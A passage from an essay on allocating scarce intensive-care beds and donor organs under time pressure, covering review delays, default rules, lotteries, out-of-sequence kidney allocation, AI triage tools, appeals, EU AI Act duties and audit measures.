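But a lot is still at stake, even though the gap between A and B is small. Giving the bed to B loses 0.15 if only lives matter, and giving it to A loses 0.30 if only life-years matter. The combined gap is small because these large losses nearly cancel out when weighted: 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.03.

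Whether a review is worthwhile therefore depends on what it could change. A reviewer who reapplies the board's weights can gain at most 0.03, but one who could establish which moral view was right would gain more. That reviewer would have a 60% chance of learning that A should get the bed, worth 0.60, and a 40% chance of learning that B should, worth 0.45. The average is 0.54, which is 0.09 better than giving the bed to B straight away.

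No one is likely to settle that question in half an hour. If a review has a probability *q* of settling it and otherwise changes nothing, its expected gain is 0.09*q*. A half-hour review is worth the delay only if *q* is above one third, and a ten-minute review only if *q* is above one ninth. If A and B are on a par, there may be no right answer to find. A review could still make the decision more legitimate, but the hospital would have to decide how much delay that is worth.

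Checking facts can be more useful than debating values. Suppose one patient in ten like B would refuse intensive care if asked. Giving such a patient the bed achieves nothing, whereas A would gain 0.42. Finding out what B wants therefore gains 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 on average, more than the 0.03 lost by waiting half an hour. But a nurse could ask in two minutes, so this supports asking first rather than holding a long review.

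Delay can also favour one patient. If B deteriorates at the same rate while A stays stable, their scores are level after half an hour and A leads after that, so a committee that takes longer could choose A only because of the delay.

### Too many flags for the reviewers

Reviewers may be busy with other cases when a flag arrives, even if the total workload looks manageable. Suppose a group of hospitals makes 120 allocation decisions a day, the system flags 15% of them, and each review takes 20 minutes. One person would need six hours of an eight-hour shift to review the 18 flagged cases.

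The reviewer's workload would be manageable if cases arrived at regular intervals, but when they arrive at random, they sometimes bunch together and form a queue. If every review takes the same time, a standard formula gives the long-run average wait as load × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − load)), where load is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews.

| Share of decisions flagged | Reviewing per eight-hour shift | Average wait for a reviewer |
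|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| 15% | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 18% | 7.2 hours | 90 minutes |
| 20% | 8 hours | Keeps growing |

When 15% of cases are flagged, the average flagged case takes 50 minutes from flag to decision, a loss of 0.05 at the invented rate. Review would then be worthwhile only if it had a better than even chance of settling the moral question. Raising the flagged share from 15% to 18% triples the average wait, so a hospital that slightly widens its range of permissible weights may greatly delay every review.

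If the same 18 cases arrived over a whole day and someone was always on duty, the average wait would be only about three minutes, but the hospitals would pay for 24 hours of cover to do six hours of work. Transplant centres face this problem too, as some get up to 700 organ offers a month, or about 23 a day, many of them at night.

Reviewers could start with the cases that have the least time left and skip those where little is at stake on any moral view, such as the earlier pair A and E. Looking for patterns would help more. If 10 of the 18 flags are for pairs like A and B, the board should meet once, decide how to treat such pairs and publish the answer, so that the system can stop flagging them.

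### If nobody has decided by the deadline

Some flagged cases will still run out of time for review, and the worst default is to keep waiting. If the bed stays empty, only 25 people survive per 100 pairs. Many more people survive under any of the usual defaults.

| Default rule | Who gets the bed | Survivors per 100 pairs | Years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published order, at 50 years per life | B | 70 | 2,200 |
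| System's provisional choice | B | 70 | 2,200 |
| Queue position | A | 85 | 1,000 |
| Lottery | A or B, with equal chances | 77.5 | 1,600 |
| Keep waiting | Nobody | 25 | 400 |

The first two rules agree here, but they have different authority. A board openly chose the published order, and B's rival can at least look it up. The provisional choice may rest on a scale that a programmer picked for convenience. If reviewers miss many deadlines, that scale becomes the hospital's policy on its busiest nights, though no one voted for it.

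Queue position is quick and easy to check. Allocating by it saves the most lives here only because A happened to arrive first, and would save the fewest if B had. The earlier objections to first come, first served also still apply.

Reviewers can also exploit a default they know about. Under the published order, a reviewer who favours B can let the deadline pass without giving a reason. A lottery removes most of this temptation, since doing nothing gives neither patient an advantage.

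### The case for a lottery

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek gave the most radical argument for lotteries. He imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin because, he argued, each of the six stands to lose their own life and nobody suffers the loss of five lives. On this view, A's larger survival gain is no reason to deny B an equal chance.

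John Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, one of them must get nothing, but a lottery can give both a chance. Broome also accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh fairness. His argument doesn't require the claim that five deaths are no worse than one, which most people find hard to accept.

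A lottery can give better odds to people with stronger claims. Some American hospitals used weighted lotteries for scarce COVID-19 drugs. Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh developed the best-known one in 2020, for remdesivir. It gave better odds to essential workers and people from disadvantaged areas, and worse odds to patients expected to die within a year from another illness. White and Derek Angus pointed out that allocating a new drug at random also lets doctors compare winners with losers to learn whether it works.

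However, weighting the lottery brings back the original dispute. A gets the bed 57% of the time if the chances follow survival gain, but 25% of the time if they follow expected life-years. Someone still has to choose between these measures, just as the board had to settle its credences before it could use proportional chances.

Chang's objection to tossing a coin between options on a par concerns only how the options relate to each other, which she distinguishes from outside reasons such as saving time. A hospital that draws lots at the deadline has an outside reason, because delay makes the bed less useful. It can draw lots without pretending that the result shows which patient had the better claim. Chang's objection is stronger against a hospital that draws lots for a drug it won't hand out until next week, because people still have time to decide.

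Where a published order exists, following it seems the best default. Without one, I would choose an equal lottery over the system's provisional choice, even though respondents in Keßler and Krumpal's survey rated a pure lottery low on fairness. The lottery loses some lives or years of life compared with the best choice on either view, but it prevents a designer's unexamined weights from determining the outcome.

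### What happened when organisations skipped the list

American organ allocation is a large real example of discretion under time pressure. The country's 55 organ procurement organisations are non-profit groups that recover organs from dead donors and find recipients. They are supposed to follow the ranked list that a computer generates for each organ. When an organisation fears that an organ will spoil, it may skip patients on the list, which is called allocation out of sequence. It often does this by making an "open offer" that lets a willing transplant centre pick any of its own patients.

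Allocating organs out of sequence, by skipping patients on the waiting list, used to be rare. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that about one transplanted organ in 45 was allocated this way in 2018 and nearly one in five by 2024. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports 328 such kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of all transplants of kidneys from deceased donors that year. Organ procurement organisations also began skipping patients much earlier in the list, typically at position 466 in 2020 and position 29 by 2024.

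To find out who benefited, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor should be of similar quality, so a difference between the recipients is unlikely to be due to the donor.

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
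| White recipients | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before ever needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median hours on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |

Some of this is expected, because the list ranks kidney patients mainly by waiting time and anyone who skips far down it will reach people who have waited less. But that is also why skipping does harm. The people passed over were near the top, typically because they had waited longest, and their doctors often didn't know that a kidney had been available.

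The recipients of the two kidneys survived about equally well, and so did the kidneys, so skipping the list brought no clear medical gain. In 2024, organisations sent the second kidney to the centre that had just accepted the first in only 14.8% of cases, although this seems the obvious way to save time. Yu and colleagues suggest that a centre may not want to take the same risk twice. The comparison between the two kidneys is imperfect, because the registry doesn't record damage to one kidney, and 58% of those placed out of sequence were right kidneys, whose shorter vein makes them harder to transplant.

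### Did skipping the list save organs?

Jesse Schold, one of Yu's co-authors, explained the organisations' motive in an interview with CU Anschutz: "They're just trying to find a home for it." The motive makes sense. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that about one donated organ in five goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time.

Some evidence suggests that the organisations did pick out difficult kidneys. In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a donor's kidneys would go unused, using only what was known before the first offer. The average predicted risk was 28% for donors whose kidneys were placed in sequence, 40% for those with a kidney placed out of sequence and 70% for those whose kidneys nobody used. Kidneys placed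 out of sequence were therefore harder to place than most, but *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that 41% of them came from the better half of the quality scale.

That study also found no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys used between 2020 and 2023. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* notes that the share of unused organs rose along with out-of-sequence allocation. But organisations were also recovering more organs of marginal quality, which would increase both, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

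The trend then reversed. When he and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, they found that out-of-sequence placements fell from 20.2% of kidney transplants to 16.8%, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons used rose from about 70% to 72%. Less skipping evidently didn't cause a collapse in kidney use, but nobody has shown that it caused the improvement. OPTN also changed its kidney quality score between the two years, federal pressure was increasing, and organisations recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys.

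I think skipping the list saved some kidneys that would have spoiled and redirected many others that would have been placed anyway. No one knows how many fall into each group, partly because the records don't include cases where an organisation tried to skip the list and still failed to place the kidney.

### The federal response

In February 2025 the US health secretary ordered OPTN to deal with the problem, and OPTN (2025) replied in March with plans for clearer policies and better compliance. Many organisations had relied on a federal rule about preventing waste. The health department said this rule lets a transplant centre redirect an organ that would otherwise be wasted, but doesn't let a procurement organisation make offers out of order.

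The warning may have been enough to change behaviour. In May, HRSA (2025) said that early data suggested better compliance since the order. A public dashboard followed on 27 August. The share of transplants that skipped patients was 19% in 2024 and 15.2% in June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) told regulators that the problem had largely resolved itself for lungs, though it was also arguing against the emergency change to the lung score.

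Monitoring can miss skipped patients when records are inaccurate. In a letter about the accuracy of transplant data, HRSA (2025) described centres that accept an organ for one patient and then give it to a backup candidate. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no", so a skipped patient looks like one who refused. HRSA's *A Year in Review* lists new dashboards, standard definitions and monitoring tools among the later steps.

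By late 2026, federal attention had turned to the organisations' overall performance. In August the health department moved to decertify Network for Hope, which serves parts of four states, over patient safety failures (Mukherjee, 2026, *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*). In October a Florida judge cleared a new rule meant to remove poorly performing organisations. The rule could cause more turmoil, according to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*. Yu and colleagues blame the rise in skipping patients partly on earlier rules that judged organisations by how many of their organs reached a patient. Organisations can lose their contracts over unused organs and be investigated for skipping patients, so they need a lawful way to move quickly.

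### A published trigger

Ashlagi and Roth propose that the computer make a new priority list whenever important information arrives, such as a biopsy result or a refusal. Each offer would go to the top patient on the current list, so nobody would need to skip anyone. If a kidney looked excellent before surgery but poor afterwards, the computer would stop offering it to young patients who are likely to wait for a better one.

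Early signs predict fairly well whether a donor's kidney will go unused. In Guan and colleagues' data, about 28% of donors had a kidney that went unused. The figure was 35% when one centre had refused for several patients at once before the organ's removal, and 88% when five had. By the time of removal, their model, which also used such refusals, scored 0.90 at distinguishing donors whose kidneys went unused from the others (0.5 would be guesswork). Without refusals, it scored only 0.88 three hours later, even with biopsy results.

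Once an organ passes the trigger, the organisation could offer it to several centres at once and give it to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts. The United Kingdom's fast-track scheme offers an organ to every centre at once after a few refusals for reasons related to the organ. The United Kingdom has only 12 centres, whereas the United States has more than 200, so American organisations would need to contact only some centres at a time. Surgeons would also spend time assessing organs that then went to patients at other centres.

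Such a trigger still involves a value choice. Setting it at a 40% risk of non-use would save more organs than setting it at 80%, but would pass over more of the patients who had waited longest. But a committee could debate the number in advance, and patients could find out what it was. Hospitals could do the same for beds by publishing how long a flag stays open before the default applies.

### Predicting what the reviewer would choose

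Another way to save time is to have software imitate the decisions of a chosen person. In 2022 the American military research agency DARPA started a programme called In the Moment to develop such software for triage in emergencies where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) used written triage scenarios to test whether language models can follow an assigned attribute, such as risk aversion, fairness or moral desert (the view that people who behave better deserve more help). Each possible answer fits a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers told small models, including versions of Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2, which attribute to follow and counted how often they picked the matching answer. They also tried asking the same question several times and combining the answers. Much stronger models have since replaced all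 of these.

A later system, *ALIGN* (2025), shows how much the choice of attribute matters. In one scenario, a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more seriously. Without instructions, the model treats the thief first. When told to give weight to moral desert, it treats the person who intervened first because of their greater "moral merit". Most intensive-care guidelines that mention social value reject it as a reason for priority, so a hospital might well forbid this choice, but the software would still follow the instruction.

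In the Moment also funded *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which applies decision-maker matching to choosing health insurance, a much less urgent problem. In all this work, success means matching the chosen attribute, so a high score doesn't mean that more patients would survive or that the person being copied would stand by the decision afterwards.

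The triage attributes would not settle the choice between A and B either. One attribute is utilitarianism, but a utilitarian could count lives or years of life, and the two counts favour different patients. The hospital would need a more precise profile and would have to decide whose to use. Copying whichever doctor was on duty would bring back the inconsistency between doctors. Using a single board-approved profile would amount to applying a published rule, which a simple formula could do in less than a second.

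## Records, appeals and audits after the decision

B has a 50% chance of dying even with the bed, and A has an 80% chance of dying without it. If their fates are independent, both patients will die in 40 of every 100 cases where B gets the bed. A's family may conclude from B's death that the hospital chose wrongly, but a reviewer with good reasons for choosing B would still often see both patients die.

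To judge whether the hospital handled the case properly, reviewers need a record of what it knew and did at the time, completed before anyone knows who survived.

### What the record should hold

Suppose a reviewer chooses B at 14:12, eight minutes before the deadline. The record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | A: aged 70, 80% chance of survival with the bed, 20% without, 10 years ahead. B: aged 35, 50% with, 5% without, 40 years ahead. Both want intensive care. |
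| Evaluations considered | Most lives favours A. Most life-years and sickest first favour B. Equal chance favours neither. |
| Weights used | Board's permissible range: 0.5 to 0.9 on survival gain, or 40 to 360 years per life. No single weight, because the hospital has no published rule. |
| Flag | Yes, at 13:50. A scores 0.375 to 0.555 and B scores 0.45, so the permissible weights disagree. |
| Recommendation shown | None |
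| Who decided | The triage officer on duty, who treats neither patient |
| Choice | First "can't decide", then B |
| Reason given | "B gains three times as many expected years." |
| Time taken | 22 minutes: 6 waiting for the officer and 16 in review |

The computer can fill in most of this, so the officer only has to choose and type one sentence. That sentence may be the least reliable entry, as Cox's argument about judges suggests that an officer's stated reason may not match how they reached the decision. The times and the first judgment are harder to alter afterwards to look better.

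The range of weights matters even when the system flags nothing. With a range of 0.3 to 0.6, the system would have given B the bed automatically, and a record of only "no flag" would make the case look clear-cut. The hospital should keep records of unflagged cases and of the patients who did not get a bed. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* similarly calls for hospitals to document every patient's assessment and the resulting decision.

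### Who decides, and who hears an appeal

A triage officer applies the allocation rules during a shortage. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, examined 32 official American procedures that were public in June 2023. They report that most states with such procedures advise keeping triage officers separate from the team treating the patient. One person or a team can do the job, and some states are vague about who should be on the team.

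An earlier review, *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, covered 26 guidelines. Fifteen recommended a triage committee independent of patient care, and the other 11 did not say who should decide. States that wanted separate committees hoped to make decisions more objective and spare bedside doctors some distress. But a triage officer may have to estimate survival for a disease outside their specialty, in a patient they have never met.

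Appeals usually concern whether the officer followed the rules. New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines, described in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, allow an immediate appeal only on procedural or technical grounds, such as a failure to consider all the clinical criteria before deciding to withdraw a ventilator. Reviewers then check all cases periodically. The Thai proposal provides for an immediate appeal, followed by a majority vote of a review committee.

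Even a procedural appeal is difficult when the rules are vague. Of the 32 procedures that Ennis and colleagues studied, 20 listed medical conditions that could lower a patient's priority or exclude them, and 16 of those let officers consider similar unlisted conditions. One state's criterion for severe dementia was "loss of ability to smile", which a family could hardly prove an officer had misapplied.

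### When the bed is already taken

Patient A may die before an appeal is decided. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge using protocolized communication* suggests that a review committee give a binding answer quickly, for example within a day. A patient who can't wait would get intensive care in the meantime, on the understanding that doctors may withdraw it if the appeal fails. This works if the unit can find another bed for a day. If B has the only bed, A's appeal can't succeed unless the unit takes it from B.

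It is possible to take back a bed or ventilator, but not a transplanted kidney. Of the 26 state guidelines, 22 discussed withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. A patient whom the system wrongly passed over for a kidney could get priority for the next one, but that would move someone else down the list. A will probably die without the bed, so a later ruling may bring only an explanation, an apology or grounds for a legal claim.

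Deciding earlier leaves more time for an appeal. *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* describes a Spanish hospital committee that met at noon each day to assess patients who might need life support in the coming hours or days, including some who were still stable. A family who learned of such an assessment while the patient was stable could challenge it before a bed came free. The committee also kept a daily register, which researchers later used to study its work.

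People can also challenge the rule itself before anyone loses a bed because of it. In March 2020 a disability group in Alabama filed a complaint about a 2010 state document that said people with severe intellectual disabilities might be "poor candidates for ventilator support" (*Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities*). The federal Office for Civil Rights worked to resolve complaints about at least five states' plans. It told states to avoid excluding whole categories of patients, and its 2022 guidance advised against considering survival long after discharge.

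An American hospital that followed that guidance could not use B's 40 future years as a reason to choose B over A. But rules change slowly, and in June 2023, 11 of the 32 procedures still excluded patients with listed conditions, although five of those 11 listed only conditions likely to cause death almost immediately. Twenty-one still considered survival after discharge, most often over six months or a year.

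### Is an accurate system enough?

A's family can't check whether the hospital followed its rule if nobody can explain how the system ranked the patients. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue that procedural fairness requires explainable allocation, because without it people can't hold anyone accountable, detect bias or see how the process works. They use liver transplants as their main example. They accept that accuracy also matters for justice, because better predictions let scarce resources do more good.

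The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI. Doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin and lithium without fully understanding why they work. London thinks the priority should be testing whether a system gets the right results, and that demanding an explanation could force a hospital to use a less accurate system. Rueda and colleagues reply that some medical systems are both accurate and explainable, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

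London's argument holds for the forecasts about A and B. If about half of patients like B survive with a bed, the hospital has good reason to trust a 50% forecast, even from a model that nobody can fully explain. But no clinical trial can show whether 12 more expected years outweigh 15 percentage points of survival gain. That part of the decision needs a moral reason, which A's family should be able to hear. Another difference is that lithium is meant to help the patient who takes it, whereas A loses the bed for B's benefit.

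An explanation still has to tell people what matters, which the published formula for the British Transplant Benefit Score failed to do.

*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) proposes five grounds for challenging a machine's moral decisions. If the software had chosen B, A's family might use them as follows.

| Ground | What A's family might argue |
|---|---|
| Ethical | Saving the most lives favours A. |
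| Epistemological | The system had the wrong facts, because A's chance without the bed was 10%, not 20%. |
| Explainable | Nobody can say which weight the system used. |
| Empirical | Patients like B survive less often in practice than the system predicts. |
| Evaluative | Nobody had the power to correct or override the choice. |

The ethical ground is too broad for appeals about individual patients. Aijaz allows a challenge based on any valid ethical theory, but in a contested case the losing patient can always cite one. If A had got the bed, B's family could have appealed on the basis of life-years. A panel that accepted such arguments would have to uphold every appeal or impose its own preference. The panel can instead check the other four grounds, which don't require it to choose between the moral views, and leave ethical challenges to the board that sets the rule.

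Aijaz acknowledges that in healthcare there isn't always time to challenge a decision immediately, and that a problem is easier to contest once it affects a whole community. This is another reason to keep records that let people compare cases.

### What European law requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The list of these systems in Annex III, as published by the Future of Life Institute, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This probably covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department. It is less clear whether it covers software that ranks ward patients for intensive care or people on an organ waiting list.

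Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services. The European Commission's example is software that checks eligibility for preventive screening. But A and B are both eligible for intensive care, and the dispute is about who comes first. Some AI is also high-risk because it is part of a medical device.

A simple scoring rule may not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people. A machine-learning model that supplies the survival forecasts would normally count. Under draft Commission guidelines, as described by the law firm Osborne Clarke, several AI systems that form one larger system may count as a single system, which is high-risk if any module has a use listed in Annex III.

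The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates, which had not changed by early December 2026.

| Provision | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
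| AI Act, Article 12 | The system automatically logs events. | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee the system, understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system assigns oversight to competent people with authority, and generally keeps logs for at least six months. | Same dates |
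| AI Act, Article 86 | People can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions. | 25 May 2018 |

Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether A's family could rely on the article before then. They couldn't use it at all if the software were high-risk only as a medical device.

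For a triage system that a hospital starts using before December 2027, the high-risk rules generally apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

*EU AI Act Article 86* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers only solely automated decisions, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply when a person makes the final choice. Article 22 matters most when a reviewer misses the deadline and software gives B the bed by default. The hospital would then need an exception, such as a law authorising the decision with suitable safeguards, and would have to meet further conditions for using health data.

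Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply when a reviewer signs off on a decision. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court might likewise treat a hospital's rankings as automated decisions if its reviewers approve every one.

Neither law specifies how many years of life should count as much as one life saved, who may choose that number, or when a system must flag a moral conflict. Article 86 may require the hospital to reveal its weights as a main element of the decision, but the text isn't explicit. Article 14 lets reviewers override the system but doesn't require the system to show them the competing moral evaluations, and reviewers who don't know that a case is contested have little reason to intervene.

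### What an audit should measure

An audit can reveal problems that no single appeal would. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two rules to 40,439 past intensive-care admissions in which patients received ventilators. New York's rule put 9% of the admissions in the lowest priority group, White and Lo's rule put 4% there, and only 1.6% were in the lowest group under both.

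The patient left hospital alive in 39% of the admissions that New York's rule ranked lowest and 56% of those that White and Lo's rule ranked lowest. Because these patients had all received ventilators, the study could show how many survivors each rule would have put last. A hospital could test its own rule on last year's patients in the same way.

It should also track four measures of how people use the system.

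| Measure | Calculation | Bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged cases ÷ all decisions | Near zero while a panel finds many missed conflicts, or too high for reviewers to keep up |
| Reviewer agreement | Reviews that match the system's choice ÷ all reviews | Close to 100% in contested cases, or much higher when reviewers can see the system's choice |
| Override rate by patient group | Rejected recommendations ÷ all recommendations for patients in that group | A large gap that differences between the cases don't explain |
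| Delay | Time from flag to decision | Waits that use up much of the benefit, or frequent missed deadlines |

A flag rate that looks reasonable can still be too low. In the earlier example, the system flags 18 of 120 daily decisions. Suppose a panel checks a random 100 unflagged cases and finds that 12 are contested. That suggests the system misses about 12 contested cases among the 102 unflagged decisions each day. If all 18 flagged cases are contested, the system catches about 60% of contested cases, and that is the most it could be catching.

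High agreement is also ambiguous, because reviewers may share the system's values or just accept its answer. To find out which, the hospital can hide the system's choice from a random half of reviewers. If 97% agree when they can see the choice and 65% when they can't, seeing it is probably changing many decisions. Agreement of 30% would suggest that reviewers reject the board's weights, and the board should find out why before telling them to comply.

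Suppose the system recommends 200 patients from each of two ethnic groups for intensive care, and reviewers override 40 of the recommendations in one group and 20 in the other. If the true override rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Auditors should then read the recorded reasons for the overrides, because more patients in one group may have refused intensive care, which would help explain the gap. With only 20 patients per group, four overrides against two would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

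The rule can still be unfair when override rates are equal, because it may rarely recommend patients from one group. Ennis and colleagues warn that rules based on chronic illness can disadvantage Black, Hispanic and Native American patients, who have higher rates of such illness. The audit should therefore also compare how often each group gets the resource. In the EU, the 2026 amendments allow organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when this is strictly necessary and other data isn't enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This permission doesn't require a hospital using the system to run the check.

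Average delay can hide the worst cases. Nine reviews of 15 minutes and one of 165 minutes average half an hour, but the patient in the 165-minute case may have lost any chance of benefiting. Delay should be measured from when the case is flagged, because counting only the officer's reading time would give 16 minutes for A and B instead of 22.
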